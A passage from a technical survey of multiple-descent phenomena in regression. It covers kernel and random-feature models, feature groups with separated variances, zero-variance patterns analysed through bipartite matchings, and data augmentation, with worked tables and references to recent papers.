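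The second peak lies at p ≈ nd, which is of order n² because the theory assumes that d grows in proportion to n. In a simulation with n = 24,000 and d = 3,000, the network reaches p = n at a width of 8. It reaches p = nd at a width of 24,000, where it has 72 million parameters, an eighth of n².

The theory covers normally distributed inputs and labels generated by a very wide random network. It gives the exact error at the larger scale for the full kernel, but it describes the peak at p = n only for K₂ alone, where p equals w. Adlam and Pennington note that this does not prove that a single kernel has both peaks. Their evidence comes from simulations, all of which showed a peak near p = n and a bump near w = n. One simulation trained ReLU networks by gradient descent on 6,000 samples in 750 dimensions and averaged the results over 20 runs. At small widths, the networks' features changed during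 training, so their results differed from the kernel prediction. This gap narrowed as the width grew. The lowest error was often at infinite width, but in one noisy example it lay between the two peaks.

### One peak per type of feature

Adding a second group of features with a much smaller weight can produce a second peak in simpler models too. *Multiple Descent in the Multiple Random Feature Model* (Meng, Yao and Cao, 2024) studies random-feature regression in which the first p₁ features use the activation φ₁, the other p₂ use φ₂, and one ridge regression fits all the coefficients. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the labels are a linear function of the input plus noise. The paper derives the exact limit of the test error when n, d, p₁ and p₂ grow in proportion.

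Two extreme cases show where the peaks should be. If the two activations have the same size and shape, there is only one type of feature, and the error peaks at p₁ + p₂ = n. If φ₂ is nearly zero, only the first type matters, and the error peaks at p₁ = n, or p/n = 1 + p₂/p₁, where p = p₁ + p₂. Between these extremes, both peaks can appear. At p₁ = n, the matrix of first-type features is square and nearly singular, but the smaller second-type features act as a weak ridge penalty that keeps the peak finite.

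The proof keeps the ratio p₂/p₁ fixed and lets the explicit penalty go to zero. The error is then infinite at p = n and finite just before and after it. At p₁ = n, the error grows without bound as φ₂ shrinks, but it stays finite at any fixed point between these two points. It also approaches a finite value as p goes to infinity. So the curve has at least two peaks when φ₂ is small enough. The theorem gives no general threshold for how small φ₂ must be.

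Simulations with n = 1,000, d = 300 and a penalty parameter of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴ matched the formula closely. The table lists some of the cases, with the activations ordered from large to small. ELU is a smooth version of ReLU.

| Activations | Ratio of feature counts | Peaks at p/n |
|---|---|---|
| ELU(3x), ReLU(x/4) | 1 : 1 | 1 and 2 |
| ELU(3x), ReLU(x/4) | 1 : 2 | 1 and 3 |
| ReLU(9x), ReLU(x), ReLU(0.1x) | 1 : 1 : 3 | 1, 2.5 and 5 |
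| ReLU(80x), ReLU(9x), ReLU(x), ReLU(0.1x) | 1 : 1 : 1 : 3 | 1, 2, 3 and 6 |

Each peak occurs where the types with the largest scales together have n features. In the third row, the first type alone reaches n features when p = 5n, and the first two together do when p = 2.5n. The extra peaks depend on the gap in scale between types. With ELU(3x) and ReLU(x) there was only the peak at p = n, and with ELU(3x) and ReLU(x/40) nearly all of the rise was at p = 2n. Meng and colleagues proved the two-peak case. For three or more types, their evidence is the exact error formula and simulations with three and four types.

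The same count locates the second peak for the neural tangent kernel. The w second-layer features have larger weights than the wd first-layer features, by a factor of order d. With p₁ = w and p₂ = wd, the rule gives a peak at w = n, or equivalently p/n = 1 + d.

### Does the horizontal axis create the peaks?

Curth and colleagues argue that such curves come from changing more than one kind of complexity along a single axis. Their clearest case is the decision-tree experiment by Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, in which the number of parameters grew first by adding leaves to a single tree and then, once the tree was at full size, by averaging more trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves with the number of trees fixed, the error curve was U-shaped or L-shaped, but when they varied the number of trees with the leaves fixed, the error only fell. The peak appeared wherever the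 experimenter switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could remove it. They found the same for gradient boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, where the switch was from adding boosting rounds to averaging several boosted models.

In random-feature regression, the switch follows from the minimum-norm rule rather than an experimenter's choice. It occurs at p = n, where additional features stop adding fitted directions and start improving the n existing ones. This explains a single peak well, but it does not fully explain Meng and colleagues' second peak. Past p = n, the number of fitted directions stays at n and features of both types are added in a constant ratio, yet the error rises again as p₁ approaches n.

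This rise comes from another factor in the noise formula, the component of a new input along the weak directions, which grows. The smallest singular value cannot explain the rise, because once p exceeds n, added columns can only raise it or leave it unchanged. While p₁ is well below n, the weakest directions consist almost entirely of small features, and a new input's values along them are also small. Near p₁ = n, some weak directions consist of large features, and the new input's large values along them magnify the noise.

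The argument by Curth and colleagues extends to this case when applied to each type of feature separately. The large features add fitted directions until p₁ = n and improve them afterwards, so each peak still marks a switch between the two, but the scales of the features determine where the switch occurs. The argument does not apply to the peak at n = d, where the model stays the same and only the data grow.

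Curth and colleagues recovered the U shape by plotting the error against an effective number of parameters. Each model they studied predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, Σᵢ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. They define the effective number as n times the average of Σᵢ sᵢ(x)² over the inputs of interest. An interpolating model returns each label at its training input, so as p grows this number stays at n on the training inputs but can fall on new ones.

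With independent noise of variance σ², the variance of a prediction is σ²Σᵢ sᵢ(x)². So for a fixed set of weights, the effective number of parameters is n times the variance, divided by σ². In isotropic linear regression with n = 100, it is about 102 for 50 features, 1,000 for 90 features and 11 for 1,000 features. By definition, the variance is a straight line when plotted against this number. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, therefore object that the measure rules out double descent by construction. The objection is sound for the variance. The U shape is a useful description of how these models work, but it is not independent evidence that the peak was an artefact.

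### Evidence from trained networks

Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, and Allerbo and Schön have since studied the question with a measure that does not depend on the test error. The measure is 1 minus the average squared cosine similarity between the feature vectors of pairs of inputs. It is close to 0 when the feature vectors are nearly parallel and close to 1 when they are nearly perpendicular. For a network, the features are again the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. These change during training, so the final score is an average over the training steps, with each step weighted by how much it reduced the loss.

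Random Fourier features (random-feature regression with cosine activations) and random forests still showed double descent when plotted against this measure. Networks and gradient boosting did not, because their measured complexity eventually fell as they got larger. On the handwritten digits, the networks' second descent began exactly where Belkin and colleagues had changed how they initialised the weights, which supports the argument about mixed axes. On CIFAR-10, Allerbo and Schön used the same initialisation throughout, and the error still peaked when they plotted it against the number of hidden units.

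*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) claims that effective dimensionality, the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine well, rises and then falls as parameters are added, both in linear models and in a deep image network. Curth and colleagues had rejected this measure for linear regression because it does not fall past p = n. They are right if the features and the threshold for "well determined" stay fixed, since adding a column to X cannot decrease the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. The count can fall only if something else changes with p, such as the scale of the features.

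Two other recent experiments on trained networks show no second peak as width grows. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports tests on handwritten digits using networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 10,000 units and several training-set sizes. Once the networks fitted their training data, the test error fell steadily with width. For training sets of up to 10,000 images, the tested range includes w = n, the width at which the kernel theory predicts the extra peak. But few of the digits are mislabeled, so these results are weak evidence about noisy data.

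In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, Kim, Sun and Liang (2026) trained six networks on 500 samples of a noisy function of 20 inputs. The test error was 0.05 for the smallest network (141 parameters), about 0.15 for those with 441 to 661 parameters, and 0.21 for one with more than a million. There was no peak near 500 parameters and no second descent, although the networks differed in depth as well as width.

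A peak can also appear as the width grows for a reason unrelated to noise. In *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, Yu (2025) studied multilayer networks trained with path regularisation, which penalises the products of the weights along each route from input to output. He proved that the error itself falls, rises and falls again as the width grows. The penalty in his theorem is strong enough to suppress the noise at every width, so the error rises because the penalty shrinks the fit too much. Yu does not extend this explanation to networks trained without a penalty.

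## Extra peaks from the distribution of the features

Linear regression with isotropic features has one variance peak, at p = n. Kernels and random features add peaks by computing new features from the inputs, but plain linear regression can also have extra peaks if its features have suitable distributions. In plain linear regression, the features are the inputs themselves, so d = p.

Chen and colleagues had objected that an upper bound with several peaks does not prove that the error has them. They worked out how the error itself changes with d while the number of samples n stays fixed. Each sample has a long list of independent features, and the regression uses only the first d, so raising d by one adds one feature to the regression. The loss L_d is the test error of the fit, averaged over training sets, new inputs and label noise.

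### Below n, the loss cannot fall

A fitted linear model predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ. If d is below n, least squares chooses weights that rebuild the new input from the training inputs:

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = x.

This gives d equations, one per feature, for n unknown weights. Least squares uses the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. The bias is zero, so the loss is σ² times the average of that sum.

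Revealing another feature adds an equation. Any weights that solve all d + 1 equations also solve the first d, so the new minimum is over a smaller set and cannot be lower. This holds for every training set and every new input, so L_d cannot fall while d is below n, whatever the distribution of the features. Chen and colleagues also show that a single new feature can raise the loss by any desired amount.

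### Features that lower or raise the loss above n

When the dimension exceeds n, there are more weights than equations, and the argument no longer applies. Chen and colleagues prove that, from dimension n + 8 on, any sequence of rises and falls in the loss can be produced by some choice of feature distributions. The theorem sets the true coefficients to zero, so the labels are pure noise and the loss is all variance. The first n + 8 features are standard normal, which keeps the averages in the proof finite.

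The loss decreases if the next feature is normal with a small enough variance τ². The feature's n training values form a column b, and XXᵀ becomes XXᵀ + bbᵀ. On average bbᵀ is τ² times the identity matrix, so the new feature acts like a small ridge penalty and reduces the variance by an amount of order τ². The feature's coefficient and its value at a new input are both of order τ, so their product adds variance of order τ⁴, which is less than the reduction when τ is small enough.

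Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2020) used the same effect deliberately in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*. They started from a regression with 1.5 times as many features as samples and added pure-noise features with a small, tuned variance. As the number of noise features grew, the test error approached that of ridge regression on the original features with the best penalty.

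Adding a feature can raise the loss if the feature follows an equal mixture of three normal distributions centred at −μ, 0 and μ, each with a small standard deviation τ. Sometimes all n training values come from the middle component. The column b is then tiny, but a new input still has a value near μ or −μ with probability 2/3. The fitted coefficient is of order τ, so the prediction error is of order μτ. With μ = 1/τ², the squared error is of order 1/τ², which grows without limit as τ shrinks. As at p = n, the training data hardly vary along a direction in which new inputs vary a lot.

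With two samples and noise variance 1, we can work out the sequence down, up, down. The first ten features are standard normal.

| d | Feature just revealed | Average variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | standard normal | 0.29 |
| 11 | standard normal | 0.25 |
| 12 | mixture with μ = 100, τ = 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 13 | standard normal | 0.86 |

A variance of 1 is already small enough for a normal feature to lower the loss here. The curve peaks at d = 12 as well as at the interpolation threshold. With μ = 10,000 and τ = 0.01, the value at d = 12 would be about 35.

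The shape of the loss curve depends on the order of the features. If we reveal the mixture feature last, the loss falls to 0.22 at d = 12 and then rises to the same 0.86 at d = 13. The final regression is identical, but the loss has no peak at d = 12.

### Rare training sets

The large rises come from training sets in which all n values of the mixture feature fall near zero. Such a training set has probability 1/3ⁿ, which is 1 in 9 for two samples, 1 in 59,049 for ten, and about 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a hundred. With 100 samples, one would never appear in practice.

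The feature has a modest effect in all other training sets. Suppose n = 100, the earlier features are standard normal, and μ is very large. Adding a mixture feature at d = 1000 raises the variance, averaged over these sets, from 0.111 to 0.121. Adding it at d = 108 lowers the variance from 14.3 to 12.5, because the dominant new feature takes up one sample and moves the rest of the regression away from its interpolation threshold. The theorem holds for the average loss, but for large n the peaks it constructs need not be visible in any single dataset, or even in the average of many simulations.

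### Zero signal, weak signal and a moving target

When the true coefficients are all zero, the best prediction is always zero, so any fitted model does worse than predicting zero. Chen and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to random coefficients, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance ρ². Mixture features can still raise the loss by any desired amount. A normal feature with small variance τ² still lowers the variance term of the loss by order τ², but it also raises the bias by order ρ²τ² because the target has one more coefficient to learn, so the loss falls only if ρ is small enough.

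For 100 samples and isotropic features, their condition allows a total signal variance of up to about 2σ² at d = 200 and 0.12σ² at d = 1000. If the signal variance is more than twice these values, adding a normal feature with very small variance raises the loss. The same ρ must satisfy the condition at every fall in the sequence, so a long sequence requires a very weak signal.

The target also changes with d, because the labels depend on exactly the features revealed so far. L_d and L_{d+1} are therefore losses on different prediction problems. In the example by Belkin, Hsu and Xu, the target stayed fixed and the unused features acted as noise. With a fixed target, revealing a useful feature can lower the error even when d < n, so the rule that the loss cannot fall in that range depends on redefining the target. The zero-signal theorem avoids this problem only because its labels are pure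 noise at every d, which leaves nothing to learn.

Chen and colleagues point out that the same curves arise in kernel regression on ordinary normal inputs, because a suitable increasing function turns a standard normal variable into a mixture variable. This addresses the objection that features with such odd distributions don't occur in practice, but it makes the kernel the odd choice instead. They acknowledge that complex curves are rare in practice outside carefully constructed examples, and conclude that the shape of the curve comes from the interaction between the data and the learning algorithm and is not a property of the model family.

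### Two groups of features with different variances

A less artificial source of extra peaks is a large gap between the data variances of different features. Mel and Ganguli (2021), in *A Theory of High Dimensional Regression with Arbitrary Correlations between Input Features*, studied normal inputs whose p features fall into a few groups, each with its own data variance. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and n and p grow in proportion. They varied n and kept the features and target fixed, so the prediction problem does not change along the curve.

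The formula for the model's variance is σ²·D/(n − D), as for kernels with unequal weights, but each feature's data variance replaces its kernel weight. If the groups' data variances are far apart and the penalty is close to zero, the model's variance peaks whenever n equals the number of features in the group with the largest data variance, in the top two groups, in the top three, and so on. At such an n, those groups lie far above the threshold ν and the rest far below it, so D is almost n.

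Suppose there are 100 strong features with data variance 1, 100 weak features with data variance 1/R, and no penalty. At n = 100, the threshold ν is 1/√R, and the variance is exactly

σ²·(√R + 1/√R)/2.

The table gives the variance for several values of R, in units of σ².

| Samples n | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 50 |
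| 140 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 190 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 400 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For R = 10,000, the curve has two clear peaks, at 100 and 200 samples. The matrix of strong features is square at n = 100, so some of its singular values are close to zero. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ have a typical size of 100, and the weak features add about 0.01 to each. Only this addition keeps the peak finite.

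As the scales approach each other, the height of the peak at n = 100 falls in proportion to the square root of R. At R = 100, the peak is only 5.2, at about 106 samples, and the valley after it is 4.4. Once R is below about 50, the peak and the valley merge, and the variance rises steadily up to n = 200. The extra peak therefore requires the feature variances to differ by a factor of at least about 50, which is a factor of about 7 in standard deviation.

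Between the two peaks, if R is very large, the formula reduces to

σ²·(p₁/(n − p₁) + n/(p − n)),

where p₁ is the number of strong features and p the total. The left-hand term is the variance of ordinary least squares on the strong features alone. The right-hand term is the variance of an isotropic regression with p features above its interpolation threshold. At n = 140 they contribute 2.5 and 2.3.

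The eigenvalues of XᵀX/n show the same division. When the scales are far apart, Mel and Ganguli find that each group contributes its own Marchenko–Pastur distribution. For R = 10,000 and n = 100, only the strong group is visible, and its eigenvalues spread from 0 to 4. At n = 140, the strong eigenvalues lie between 0.02 and 3.4, and there are 40 new ones between about 0.00001 and 0.0002. These come from the weak features, because 100 of the 140 samples go towards determining the strong coefficients.

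Mel and Ganguli checked the theory by running ridge regression on simulated data with 100 features and between 10 and 200 samples. With two equal groups of features and R = 10,000, the error peaked at 50 and 100 samples. With three equal groups, each having 10,000 times the variance of the next, it peaked near 33, 67 and 100. The simulated errors closely matched the formula. The peaks appear in typical training sets, because the error from training on a single large dataset is close to the average over datasets.

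### Penalties and the choice of target

A small penalty removes most of an extra peak. For R = 10,000 and n = 100, adding 1 to the diagonal of XXᵀ lowers the variance from 50σ² to 4.5σ². When Mel and Ganguli chose the best penalty for each sample size, the error fell steadily as the sample grew, and they describe multiple descent as an artefact of inadequate regularisation. The tuned curve still has kinks near the former peaks, where the best penalty jumps from the scale of the large data variance to the scale of the small one.

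The best penalty can also be zero, even with label noise. Richards and colleagues proved this for the two-group model at n = p/2, where the extra peak lies. Adding a small penalty there increases the error if the signal is strong enough and lies mostly in the strong features. If it lies entirely in the strong features and R = 100, the signal variance has to be about 150 times the noise variance. The weak features already act as a penalty, so a further penalty adds more error by shrinking the strong coefficients than it removes by reducing the noise. This is consistent with the tuned curves of Mel and Ganguli, because noise this small adds little to the total error at the peak.

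Richards and colleagues also found an extra peak in the bias. The part of the target that depends on the weak features acts as extra noise, like the unlearned high-degree part of a target in kernel regression. For the example with 200 features and R = 100, their formula gives the following bias, relative to a total signal variance of 1.

| Samples n | Signal in strong features only | Signal split equally between the groups |
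|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 140 | 0.001 | 0.94 |

If the signal lies only in the strong features, the bias falls steadily as n grows. If the signal is split equally between the strong and weak features, the coefficients of the weak features must be ten times as large as those of the strong ones, and the bias peaks at n = 100, where it is 2.5 times the error of always predicting zero. Nakkiran and colleagues had already seen extra peaks in experiments. Richards and colleagues note that the variance peak also follows from older formulas for ridge regression, whereas the bias peak needed a new formula.

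*Gradient Flow in the Gaussian Covariate Model* (Bodin and Macris, 2022) extended the bias result to any number of equal groups, with no label noise and a target that depends equally on every group. With three groups, and a data variance that falls by a very large factor from one group to the next, the error grows without bound near n = d/3 and n = 2d/3. At n = d/6, d/2 and 5d/6, it is 1.5, 2.5 and 0.83 times the error of always predicting zero. There is no peak at n = d, because the model recovers the target exactly from d noiseless samples. So k groups give k − 1 peaks in the bias, whereas label noise gives k peaks in the variance.

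The same paper describes how the error changes during training. Gradient descent fits directions with small eigenvalues last, so the peaks form one after another. In an example with three groups, each with 100 times the variance of the next, the peak near n = d/3 formed first, and the one near 2d/3 finished forming only after a training time of about 10,000. Stopping earlier avoids the later peak. Bodin and Macris also compared their theory with regression on images of handwritten digits, labelled as even or odd. The predicted errors followed the measured ones, but the curve showed only ordinary double descent.

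Variances in real data often have no clear gaps between them. In image data, for example, they follow a power law. A table that mixes units, such as income in dollars and age in years, can have large gaps, and the minimum-norm rule is sensitive to them. Rescaling every column to the same variance removes gaps that come only from the units.

### Polynomial degrees as separated scales

The features of an inner-product kernel also fall into groups with separated scales, one for each polynomial degree. For the exponential kernel with d = 100, the 100 linear features each have a weight of about 0.01, and the 5,050 quadratic features each have a weight of about 0.0001. Peaks again occur when n equals the total number of features in the top groups. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that counting the features of all degrees up to r locates the peaks more accurately than counting those of degree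 r alone. Between the peaks, the two parts of the two-group variance correspond to the two terms in the bound by Liang and colleagues.

The exponential kernel's linear and quadratic weights are a factor of 100 apart, as in the two-group example with R = 100, but its variance at n = 100 is only about 0.24σ², compared with 5.1σ² in the example. The difference comes from the effective ridge, which depends on the total weight of the weaker features. In the example, the 100 weak features together have a hundredth of the total variance of the strong ones. In the kernel, the quadratic features are individually weak but so numerous that their total weight is half that of the linear features, and higher degrees add more. A kernel can therefore have widely separated scales and still have low peaks. The exponential kernel also has no weakest group, so it lacks the infinite last peak of linear regression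 and polynomial kernels.

Bodin and Macris make the connection explicit by writing kernel regression as linear regression on features whose data variances are the kernel's weights. They derive their equations for n proportional to the number of features and do not cover sample sizes that grow as a power of d. Those sample sizes require the exact formulas of Misiakiewicz and of Xiao and colleagues.

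## Extra peaks from directions in which some observations do not vary

In the regressions so far, every observation came from the same distribution. Pooled data often break this assumption. If two hospitals record different measurements and an analyst fills the gaps with averages, each hospital's rows are constant in the columns it did not record. Huang and colleagues showed that zero variances in the data can produce several peaks by themselves, and found a rule that locates the peaks from the positions of the zeros.

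The basic model is linear regression in the proportional regime, with independent Gaussian observations and a ridge penalty λ that shrinks to zero as n grows. Each observation has its own covariance and may have zero data variance along some directions. The covariances must share the same axes, so a single rotation reduces each one to a list of p data variances. These lists form an n-by-p table called the variance profile, and the zero pattern records which entries are zero. Each test input is drawn from the distribution of a randomly chosen training observation.

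In the simplest case, two groups of 50 observations vary along separate directions, say group 1 along half of the p directions and group 2 along another quarter. The fit then splits into two independent regressions, each with its own interpolation threshold. Group 1 reaches its threshold when p/2 = 50 and group 2 when p/4 = 50, so the variance peaks at p = 100 and p = 200. There is no peak at p = 133, where the groups together vary along 100 directions, one per observation. By the isotropic formulas, the variance there is 3σ² for new inputs from group 1 and 2σ² for new inputs from group 2, an average of 2.5σ².

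If the groups have some directions in common, the two regressions interact, and finding the peaks takes a more careful count.

### Pairing observations with directions

In an example with four observations, all four vary along a shared direction c, but only observations 1 and 2 vary along the private directions a₁ and a₂. A 1 marks a data variance of 1.

| | a₁ | a₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
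| Observation 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Observation 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Observation 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With three directions and four observations, the model cannot fit all the labels, so it is below the interpolation threshold by the usual count. But observations 3 and 4 give no information about a₁ and a₂. These two coefficients therefore depend on two observations, which gives a square block of random numbers that can be close to singular.

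Huang and colleagues turn this counting into a graph problem by joining each observation to every direction along which it varies. A matching is a set of such pairs in which no observation or direction appears twice, and a maximum matching has as many pairs as possible. For Gaussian data, the number of pairs in a maximum matching equals the rank of the design matrix X.

The bias depends on which directions a maximum matching can leave out. To determine whether the variance diverges, we delete all of these directions and every observation that varies along at least one of them. We call an observation forced if every maximum matching of the remaining graph includes it. The variance diverges if at least one observation is forced.

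The next table applies the rule to the small matrix with one to four private directions. The last column gives the limiting variance, as t grows, for a large dataset with the same pattern, in which each row of the small matrix stands for t identical rows and each column for t identical columns.

| Private directions | p | Pairs in a maximum matching | Directions it can leave out | Forced observations | Limiting variance |
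|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | none | none | 1.25σ² |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | none | 1 and 2 | infinite |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | all private ones | none | 3σ² |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | all private ones | none | 2σ² |

The variance is finite at p = n = 4, where it would peak for isotropic data. The matrix is square there, but its rank is only 3, because observations 3 and 4 vary only along c. Those two observations determine the coefficient of c by ordinary least squares, which contributes σ² to the variance. The model then fits three private coefficients to observations 1 and 2. The error in the coefficient of c doubles the noise in what remains of their labels after subtracting the part along c, so this fit contributes another 2σ².

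### Why the rule works

For a positive penalty, let r_l be the share of the coefficient along direction l that ridge regression fails to recover, averaged over designs. If S_il is the data variance of observation i along direction l, divided by n, then in large samples these shares solve

1 = r_l + Σᵢ S_il·r_l / (λ + Σⱼ S_ij·rⱼ), one equation for each direction l.

As λ goes to zero, r_l tends to a positive number for the directions that at least one maximum matching leaves out, and to zero for all others, so bias can remain only along the omitted directions. With three private directions in the small matrix, the limit is 1/3 for each, because two observations can determine only two independent combinations of the three coefficients.

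The variance tends to σ²/n times the sum, over all directions, of the average data variance times the rate at which r_l grows with λ near zero. In the graph that remains after the deletions, these rates v_k solve

1 = Σᵢ S_ik·v_k / (1 + Σⱼ S_ij·vⱼ).

Adding up these equations for any q of the remaining directions gives q on the left side. The right side has one term for each observation that varies along at least one of the q directions, and every term is a fraction below 1. A finite solution therefore requires more than q such observations. In the small matrix with two private directions, the left sides of the equations for a₁ and a₂ add up to 2, but the right sides add up to only two fractions below 1, so the rates are infinite.

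Huang and colleagues also proved the converse, that the equations have a unique finite solution if every set of q remaining directions has more than q observations that vary along it. They showed that this condition fails exactly when some observation is forced, so the rule and the equations agree.

The rule is quick to check on a real table. Given any maximum matching, a search finds the omissible directions in time proportional to the size of the graph. It starts at an unmatched direction, moves to any observation that varies along it, then to the direction paired with that observation, and so on. Every direction it reaches is left out by another maximum matching. With three private directions, if the matching leaves out a₃, the search moves to observations 1 and 2 and from there to a₁ and a₂, but never reaches c. A similar search from the unmatched observations finds the forced directions.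 Together, the searches give the Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition from 1958, which standard numerical software includes for sparse matrices.

### Two overlapping groups

For two groups of n/2 observations with all nonzero data variances equal, the rule reduces to three kinds of peak. The variance diverges when:

- one group has n/2 private directions, and the other group varies along at most n/2 directions in total;
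- one group varies along n/2 directions in total, and the other has more than n/2 private ones;
- the two groups together vary along n directions, and neither has more than n/2 private ones.

Suppose group 1 varies along 0.55p directions and group 2 along 0.30p, with 0.10p shared. Group 1 then has 0.45p private directions and group 2 has 0.20p. Neither group varies along the remaining 0.25p directions, which have no effect on the test error because new inputs do not vary along them either.

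Group 1 has n/2 private directions at p/n = 1/0.9 = 1.11. Group 2 varies along only 0.33n directions at that point, so the variance peaks there. Group 2 varies along n/2 directions at p/n = 1/0.6 = 1.67, where group 1 has 0.75n private directions, so the variance peaks there too.

The third candidate is p/n = 1/0.75 = 1.33, where the two groups together vary along exactly n directions, as at an ordinary interpolation threshold. However, group 1 has 0.6n private directions and only 0.5n observations, so a maximum matching leaves out 0.1n of those directions and pairs only 0.9n observations. Once we delete group 1 and its private directions, group 2 has 0.5n observations for 0.4n directions, and no observation is forced.

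Solving the equations gives the whole variance curve for this example.

| p/n | Variance, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 7.2 |
| 1.11 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 13 |
| 1.33 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | 12 |
| 1.67 | infinite |
| 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.2 |

The excluded candidate lies almost exactly at the lowest point between the two peaks. At the classical threshold, p = n, the variance is rising toward the first peak and shows no distinct feature.

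The bias is zero up to the first peak, and between the peaks it comes only from group 1's private directions. Huang and colleagues used a signal with the same coefficient in every direction and total squared length 1 in their simulations. With that signal, the bias at p/n = 1.33 is about 0.04, while always predicting zero gives an error of 0.43, so the variance determines the shape of the curve.

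### The sweep in which two peaks merge

Huang and colleagues tested the rule by varying ρp, the number of group 2's private directions, while keeping group 1 and the shared directions as in the example. The rule predicts peaks at the following positions.

| ρ | Peaks at p/n |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.11 and 2.50 |
| 0.20 | 1.11 and 1.67 |
| 0.30 | 1.11 and 1.25 |
| 0.35 | 1.11 |
| 0.45 | 1.00 |

As ρ increases, the peak from group 1's private directions stays in place while the other moves towards it, and they meet at ρ = 0.35. Beyond that value, group 1 no longer runs out of observations before the two groups together do, and the candidate peak that failed at ρ = 0.20 becomes the only peak, at p/n = 1/(0.55 + ρ). The simulated curves had two well-separated peaks that merged as the rule predicts.

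In this experiment, a random rotation mixed the directions, so no column of the raw table was constant for either group and the zero variances were not visible there. The rule applies to the shared axes of the covariances.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the sweep with heavy-tailed data, drawing the entries from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1. Its third moment is infinite, so the theorem's conditions do not hold, but the risk curves were almost indistinguishable from the Gaussian ones. This makes sense because the peaks come from square blocks in the pattern, and heavy tails do not change where the zeros are. In further simulations with three groups, there were more peaks when the groups' blocks became square at different values of p/n.

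### Full-rank groups that do not share axes

If every observation has a positive data variance along every shared axis, the graph joins every observation to every direction. A maximum matching then has min(n, p) pairs, so the rule gives a single divergence, at p = n, however much the observations differ. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for full-rank covariances that do not share axes, where no rotation reduces the problem to a table of variances.

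Half of the conjecture follows from the row-distance argument for isotropic features. Suppose all eigenvalues of all the covariances lie between α_min and α_max. For p above n, the squared distance from any row of X to the span of the others is at least α_min times a chi-squared variable with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The average variance is therefore at most

σ²·(α_max/α_min)·n/(p − n − 1),

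which is finite for every p above n + 1. Below p = n, the corresponding argument uses the columns of X, and these are not independent when the groups have different axes. That is the part that still needs a proof.

The supporting simulation used 150 observations in three groups of 50. Each group's data had variance 1 along half of its axes and 0.1 along the other half, and the three groups' axes were rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees. The error had one peak, at p/n = 1. Two-group controls with other full-rank covariances gave the same result.

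These simulations are weak evidence about finite peaks. The conjecture concerns points where the variance diverges, but a full-rank design can also have a high, finite extra peak. Mel and Ganguli's model has such a peak only when the data variances differ by a factor of about 50 or more. The three-group simulation used a factor of 10, so its curve would probably have had one visible peak even if larger gaps between the variances can add others.

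### Data augmentation

The same theory covers dependent observations if their dependence is a sum of a fixed number of components that share axes, each combining one covariance across observations with one across directions. Rotating both the rows and the columns then turns the design into independent observations with a variance profile.

Data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of each sample to a training set, creates this kind of dependence. Huang and colleagues made 5 copies of each of 100 isotropic samples. They divided the p coordinates into blocks of b neighbours and, in each copy, shuffled the coordinates within every block. The true coefficients were all equal, so shuffling did not change the correct label. Each copy received its own label noise.

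Shuffling a block doesn't change its sum, so the five copies of a sample differ only along directions orthogonal to the block sums. The rotation gives 100 averages, one per original sample, which vary along all p directions, and 400 contrasts between copies, which do not vary along the p/b block sums. Gaussian data with these covariances should have the following peaks.

| Block size b | Block sums equal the 100 averages | Remaining directions equal the 400 contrasts |
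|---|---|---|
| 2 | p/n = 2 | p/n = 8 |
| 3 | p/n = 3 | p/n = 6 |

Here n is the number of original samples. The count of all 500 augmented rows, p/n = 5, gives no peak in either case.

In the experiment, the curve for unaugmented data had a single peak, while the curves for blocks of 2 and 3 each had additional ones. Huang and colleagues report that the peak positions agree with the zero pattern. The theorem does not cover this design because shuffled copies are not jointly Gaussian, but the researchers conjecture that the Gaussian result carries over. With 200 features, the unaugmented regression is well past its peak and has a variance of about σ², but adding augmented copies with blocks of 2 moves it onto a new peak.

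The extra peak depends on how the copies get their labels. If all five copies of a sample reuse the same label, as is common in practice, they share the same label noise. That noise cancels in the contrasts, so the square block of contrasts has none to magnify. Huang and colleagues found that the extra peak appeared when they gave each copy fresh label noise.

### Pooling real and generated data

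Synthetic data from a generative model often vary along fewer directions than the real data. Huang and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on 9,920 gene-expression profiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of tumour and normal-tissue samples, and used it to generate 9,920 more. The network's output is a linear function of its last hidden layer, which has 1,024 units, so the generated profiles vary along at most 1,024 directions.

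The profiles cover 20,531 genes. If the real data vary in all 20,531 directions and the generated data in 1,024, there are 19,507 directions in which only the real data vary, and observing the peak they cause would require that many real samples. Only 9,920 were available, so Huang and colleagues kept the 6,144 leading principal components of the real data. They standardised the real and generated samples separately and pooled them. For each training-set size n, they drew 60 random training sets from the pool.

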